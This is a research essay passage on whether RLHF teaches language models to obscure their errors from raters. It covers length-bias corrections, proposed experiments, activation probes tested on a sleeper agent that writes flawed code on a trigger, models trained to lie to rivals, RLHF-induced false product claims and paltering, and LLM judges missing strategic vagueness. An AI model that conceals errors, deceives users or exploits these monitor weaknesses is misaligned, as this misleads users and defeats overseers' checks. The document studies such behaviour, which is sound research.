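The legibility tax, the finding that clearer solutions were less often correct, does not necessarily support the information view, because the model may have needed the extra text to find an answer rather than to explain it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated the two tasks. They trained one model, the solver, only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

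The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role it argues for a wrong one. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator can't earn a positive reward, however convincing its text. But under RLHF, a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one.

Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
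|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game in the last row is Kim and Lee's own adaptation, with smaller models and several changes to the training. They note another possible cause of its low accuracy, which is that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

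The tax disappeared, but the second result is less impressive than it looks. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it, so preserving accuracy mostly required copying a number, which the translator did 99.8 percent of the time on the test problems. That rate doesn't show whether the text above the number supports it, and Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the solutions.

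They do report that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their printed example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The first translation was wordy, but it showed that 42 + 126 = 168. The version after eight rounds calculated 126, left out the addition and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The shorter text is easier to read, but in this case it is not easier to check, because a reader has to do the missing addition to find out which answer is right.

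Even so, the method could help test the information view. If a translator can remove most of the complexity and experts find that nothing useful was lost, the complexity did not carry information the reader needed. Grade-school mathematics is an easy case, and the result might differ for questions about tax or medicine.

### Reward models corrected for length

Researchers can also keep the same raters and change the reward model so that it no longer favours length. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that this correction fits the bias poorly. In their reward models, the score rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest.

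They therefore trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. They trained the reward model to keep predicting people's preferences while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the second model's predictions. Training alternated between the two models every eight steps. Zhao and colleagues report that language models trained or guided by the corrected scores were less verbose and won more comparisons after correcting for the judge's own bias toward length.

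In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 58 percent of pairs. The correction made the reward model less accurate on those pairs, more accurate on the rest and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell on those pairs only because the model relied less on length, since always choosing the longer answer would score 100 percent on them without any understanding. That is plausible, but a correction can also remove credit for useful detail.

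Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a stricter standard, in which a reward model's score for an answer would stay the same if only the answer's length changed. Testing this directly would require changing the length of every answer and nothing else, which they say is very hard to do when, for example, cutting a response from length 100 to 50. They instead group answers by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups. Equal distributions are necessary for meeting the standard but do not guarantee it.

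In their diagram of what influences a rater's preference, one arrow runs directly from features such as length to the rater's choice. That arrow could mean that raters like detail or that they miss mistakes. The correction weakens the link in either case, so getting shorter answers afterward does not show which of the two caused the bias.

Measuring how often evaluators catch errors would make the test more informative. Zhao and colleagues measured length, win rates and performance on standard benchmarks, but not error detection. Suppose evaluators catch 70 percent of a model's errors before RLHF and 50 percent afterwards, and that a length-corrected reward model brings answers back to their original length. If evaluators now catch 68 percent, length caused most of the drop. If they catch 52 percent, the main cause was something else, such as invented evidence or dense wording. If the answers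 do not get shorter, the test is weak evidence either way, because the extra length may come from the loss function.

### Matched models, different evaluators

None of these experiments changed only the people who rate the answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, but they name this as a question worth studying. A direct test would train several copies of one model and change only the evaluators. Every copy would have the same questions, output limit and number of ratings, and a loss that does not divide by length. One group of evaluators might have one minute per answer and another ten, or one group might be lay readers and another experts.

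A single panel should then judge answers from every copy under the same time limit, without knowing which copy wrote them. If each group judged only its own copy's answers, experts would catch more errors even if the answers were no clearer. The panel should include both lay readers and experts, because whom the complexity serves depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | Training evaluators get more time | Experts replace lay evaluators | The panel's judgements |
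|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic obfuscation | Plainer answers where time exposes errors | Usually plainer answers | More errors caught |
| Raters like length for other reasons | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The loss favours long wrong answers | No shorter, if the division is left in | No shorter, if the division is left in | Little change |
| Complex answers carry complex information | Perhaps more detail | More technical answers | Experts judge better; lay readers may not |

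In the second row, hurried raters may use length as a rough sign of effort and stop doing so when they have time to read. More time would then shorten the answers even if the raters had never missed a mistake. To separate this effect from that of missed mistakes, researchers could train another copy of the model on comparisons in which both answers are correct. Missed mistakes can't influence those ratings, so any wordiness this copy learns from them is incidental.

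The reward models also have to preserve the difference between the groups of evaluators. If ten-minute raters reject an invented quotation but their reward model isn't given the source, it may score the quotation as highly as the one-minute raters' model does. Before training begins, researchers should therefore check that each reward model reproduces its own raters' judgements on answers with known mistakes. They should also collect new ratings as training proceeds. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier improved through exposure to solutions that had fooled it, but raters who judge only the original model's answers miss any misleading answers that may appear later in training.

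Precision depends on the number of training runs as well as the number of judgements. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error-detection rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent, the experiment would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers per copy. But two training runs with the same evaluators can end in different styles by chance, and more judgements cannot correct for that. Each group of evaluators therefore needs several runs, which makes the experiment expensive.

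Giving evaluators different tools would produce a more distinctive pattern than giving some of them more time. Suppose one group has a calculator and another has a tool that finds quotations in the source. If complexity hides errors, the first group's model should write plain sums but may still bury its evidence in dense prose, while the second group's model should do the reverse. Neither a general preference for long answers nor a fault in the loss function would produce this pattern.

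## Does the model have to know that its answer is wrong?

A model could learn to write densely for hurried raters and plainly for careful ones without any information about which of its answers are wrong. This behavior is strategic in a broad sense if training kept the dense prose because it hid errors. In a narrower sense, "strategic" applies only to deliberate obfuscation, where a model represents its error and conceals it.

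### What makes complexity strategic

The best argument for the broad use is that it explains why the complexity is there. Many hoverflies have a wasp's stripes because birds that mistook them for wasps left them alone. The flies know nothing about wasps, but their stripes would stop helping if birds learned to tell the two apart. Someone deciding whether to hire better raters similarly needs to know whether training favored a model's dense prose because it fooled raters, whatever the model represents. Park and colleagues take a comparable view of AI deception, as Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. They call a system deceptive if it regularly leads people to believe false things and this serves some end besides telling the truth. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals.

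The best argument for the narrow use is that knowledge changes what a model can do. A model that recognises its mistakes can make its answers complex only when they are wrong, and it might do so for a new evaluator without further training. It could also report those mistakes if developers found a way to reward that.

Shkolnikov defends the narrow use with an imaginary system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time the system trades and doesn't admit it, which looks deceptive, although nothing in it chose silence for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov thinks weighting the coins towards that result would only add a bias from outside.

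This is a good objection to judging a system by its outputs alone, but the broad use also considers where the bias came from. If training had weighted the second coin towards silence because raters approved of trades they never heard about, the silence would exist because it misled them. The disagreement is over whether that history is enough to make the silence strategic. Knowing the history helps predict what better raters would change, but not whether the model could hide a mistake in a situation absent from its training.

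### Three wordy models

Suppose one model is wordy on every answer, a second is wordy when it is unsure, and a third is wordy only on answers that it rejects when asked about them separately.

Any of the three could count as strategic in the broad sense. The first might be strategic because a model that can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones can only make all of them complex. The second might be if raters missed mistakes in its wordy answers and so reinforced its hesitation. The third might not be strategic if raters never rewarded the extra words.

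On the narrow use of the term, only the third model is a strong candidate for strategic obfuscation, and even its behaviour doesn't prove it. The model may detect a mistake only when someone asks, or it may detect a problem while writing and add words to try to fix the answer.

Shkolnikov suggests a way to separate concealment from other causes of false statements. A model gains by denying an insider trade it made, but not by confessing to one it didn't make. If false denials and false confessions are equally likely, the advantage of misleading someone doesn't explain either. If only false denials are common, the advantage probably contributes to them.

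Researchers could adapt this to wordy answers by telling the model in some runs that a person will judge its explanation, and in others that a program will check only the final number. Complexity meant to hide a mistake should decrease when only the number is checked, because it can't help there, while words added to repair the answer should remain.

### What confidence should predict

The second and third models suggest a test. If a model gives its own answer a probability p of being right, its uncertainty about that judgement can be measured by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.05 when p is 95 or 5 percent. If uncertainty causes wordiness, as Zhang and colleagues' results on short answers suggest, answers with middling confidence should be the wordiest. If the model is concealing errors, answers with the lowest confidence should be the most complex, because those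 are the errors it can recognise.

With invented figures for excess complexity, in Fog points above what independent writers needed, the three models would look like this:

| Model's confidence in its answer | Wordy on every answer | Wordy when unsure | Wordy on answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If a model writes obscurely to conceal its errors, the wrong answers it believes should be as plain as its right ones, because it can't deliberately hide a mistake it doesn't recognise. Comparing errors the model recognises with errors it doesn't is therefore more informative than comparing wrong answers with right ones.

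The test works best with two options, as in Wen and colleagues' version of QuALITY, where rejecting one option means accepting the other. On an open question, a model might be sure that $36 is wrong without knowing what the shirt costs. It would have low confidence in its answer but still be uncertain about the right one, so both explanations would predict extra words. Researchers should also run the test before and after RLHF, because ratings can't have caused a pattern that was already there.

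A peak at middling confidence doesn't entirely rule out deliberate obfuscation, since a model might use complexity to hide doubt. The wording gives some indication of whether it is doing so. A hesitant answer usually shows doubt, for example by listing several candidates, while an answer meant to hide doubt would state a single conclusion firmly.

### Estimating what a model recognises

The simplest way to estimate recognition is to open a new conversation, show the model the question and its answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. The conversation should be new because the model's earlier argument for $36 could bias it towards rating that answer as right. But the reply reflects what the model works out when asked, which may differ from what it represented while writing the answer.

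Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". Suppose the model always picks its highest-scoring word until the user asks for the number, and picks at random only in that last reply. Repeated games can then end in different numbers even though they were identical until that reply, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each game beforehand. Similarly, a model asked whether an earlier answer was wrong may form its judgment only when asked.

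Testing what the model knows before it writes its answer avoids part of this problem. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the model must show, before talking to a customer, that it can work out what the customer is entitled to. This establishes that the model could recognise a false answer, but not that it does so during the conversation.

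Researchers can also ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If a model gives $35.20 in 19 attempts and $36 in one, it can probably recognise that $36 is wrong. This method doesn't depend on the model's self-reports, but a misconception could produce $36 all 20 times. The single $36 might also be an accident, because models often choose words partly at random and sometimes produce one that they scored below the right one. Shkolnikov therefore recommends comparing the scores instead of relying on the word the model produced.

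A third method is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. A probe can run while the model is still writing. However, it may learn to detect something that accompanies errors, such as the difficulty of the question, instead of the errors themselves. Finding information in the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it.

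### A probe that failed on the RLHF-trained model

Wen and colleagues tried this on their own model, using a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues developed in 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that an overlapping group of researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They built their probe from two short examples in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activations on that program lie along this direction.

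The subtraction-based probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3 percent on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed program scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result for each model. Their probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

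The RLHF-trained model may not have represented its errors, since it could learn to pass the two simple tests behind its reward without learning which programs would fail the other tests. If so, its misleading programs were not deliberate obfuscation, though they could still be strategic in the broad sense of the word.

Alternatively, the model may have represented the errors and the probe missed them. The probe's success on the sleeper agent is weak evidence that it would have found them, because the trigger switches the sleeper agent into a different mode, and a probe could detect that mode even if the model didn't represent any particular bug. RLHF gave Wen and colleagues' model no such switch to detect.

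*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail while the truth is still in the activations. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. Jayabahu first trained a probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true value was 0.6 percent, which means it ranked the two values almost perfectly in reverse. A second probe, trained on conversations with both, scored 100 percent on the same activations.

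The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may only have read a copy of it, whereas nothing in a programming puzzle indicates whether the model's program is wrong. When Jayabahu made the model infer the value, which is the case closest to Wen and colleagues' experiment, no version of the model lied reliably enough to test the probe. Wen and colleagues' probe also scored near 50 percent instead of far below it, so it didn't fail in the same way.

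The result may also depend on the point in the conversation where researchers take the reading. In an exploratory analysis of two models, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* found that when the customer asked the question, signals of the correct entitlement were similar under honest and deceptive instructions. By the final decision, the signal was weaker under deceptive instructions. According to the paper, such a signal doesn't establish belief or show what caused the deceptive answer.

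A better probe for Wen and colleagues' model would be trained on the model's own correct and incorrect programs for the same puzzles, then tested on new puzzles. Researchers should also run a probe on a different model that only reads those programs. If both probes work equally well, the errors are visible in the code, and the result is weak evidence of what the first model represented when it wrote the programs. If the probe on the first model does clearly better, it is much less likely to be detecting only errors that are visible in the code.

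### What models believe and what they claim

There is stronger evidence that RLHF can loosen the connection between a model's information and its statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had models advise shoppers on products whose features only the models could see. Training rewarded the shoppers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, claimed that a product had the feature a shopper wanted:

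| What the model's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Ignorance can't easily explain the last row, because the prompt contained the correct information. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

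They also measured this with a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth:

index = 1 − |r|

The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs. Liang and colleagues estimated the beliefs from the probability the model gave to each statement in a separate multiple-choice question. A sincere model has an r near +1 and a model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has an r near −1, so both score near 0. A model whose claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs scores 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

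The index can't distinguish indifference from selective concealment, though. One seller might know which products lack a feature and always hide this, while another praises everything without checking. Both say yes to every shopper, so their claims are equally unrelated to what they believe. But false claims rose more when the model had no information than when its information showed the feature was missing. This is some evidence that concealment isn't the whole explanation, because a model with no information has no unwelcome fact to hide.

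The extra words also seem to have contributed little to misleading people. RLHF increased both empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance) and paltering (true statements that mislead, such as mentioning a fund's past returns but omitting its risks). Liang and colleagues estimated how much each worsened people's decisions. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF, while the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled.

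### Judges that see only the text

Most evaluators can't read activations, so they have to infer intent from the answer. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models do this for ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial promotion, emotional manipulation and strategic vagueness. They define strategic vagueness as hedging and ambiguity that avoid accountability while seeming to engage with the question. To create examples, they instructed small models to be evasive about one topic, such as AI, and answer normally otherwise.

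Some judges received a description of the behaviour to look for, and others had to spot manipulation of any kind. These are the results for strategic vagueness:

| Judge | Missed, with description | False alarms, with description | Missed, without | False alarms, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.9% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 50.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
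| Claude Opus 4 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 28.8% |

Without a description, three of these judges missed nearly all the vague answers, and the fourth flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. Vagueness was unusually hard to spot. Across all ten behaviours, GPT-4.1 missed an average of 12 percent of cases when it had descriptions and 20 percent when it didn't. With the description, it caught every case of invented consensus, such as "most people think". The newer GPT-5.4 missed more on average than GPT-4.1, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge here.

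Even the good results don't show that a judge can recognise concealment. The models in these examples were instructed to be evasive, and the small models may not have known the answers they were avoiding. The comparison answers were ordinary replies on other topics. A harder and more relevant test would mix strategically vague answers with honestly uncertain ones to the same questions, since the two can be worded identically.

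### When deliberate obfuscation is rare

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are deliberately obfuscated, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are obfuscated and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15 percent. In general,

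share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of obfuscated answers the detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and b is the share of all answers that are obfuscated. To be right in half its flags, this detector would have to reduce its false alarms from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

By the same formula, if 1 percent of answers were strategically vague, only about 3 percent of the flags from either GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4 would be right when the judge had no description. GPT-4.1 would find too few of the vague answers, and Claude Opus 4 would raise too many false alarms. With a description, about 61 percent of GPT-4.1's flags would be right. But its false-alarm rate corresponds to a single mistake in about 205 answers, so the true rate could easily be higher. If the true rate were 2 percent, only 28 percent of its flags would be right.

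Given these figures, one flagged answer is not enough evidence to accuse a model of hiding a mistake. Comparing many answers from before and after training is more promising. If obfuscation rose from 1 to 5 percent of answers, the detector in the first example would flag 9.25 percent of them instead of 5.85 percent, a difference that a large sample would reveal. But the comparison requires the false-alarm rate to stay the same, and training that makes a model wordier for other reasons could raise it. Researchers would need to measure that rate again after training, using answers they have good reason to think hide nothing.
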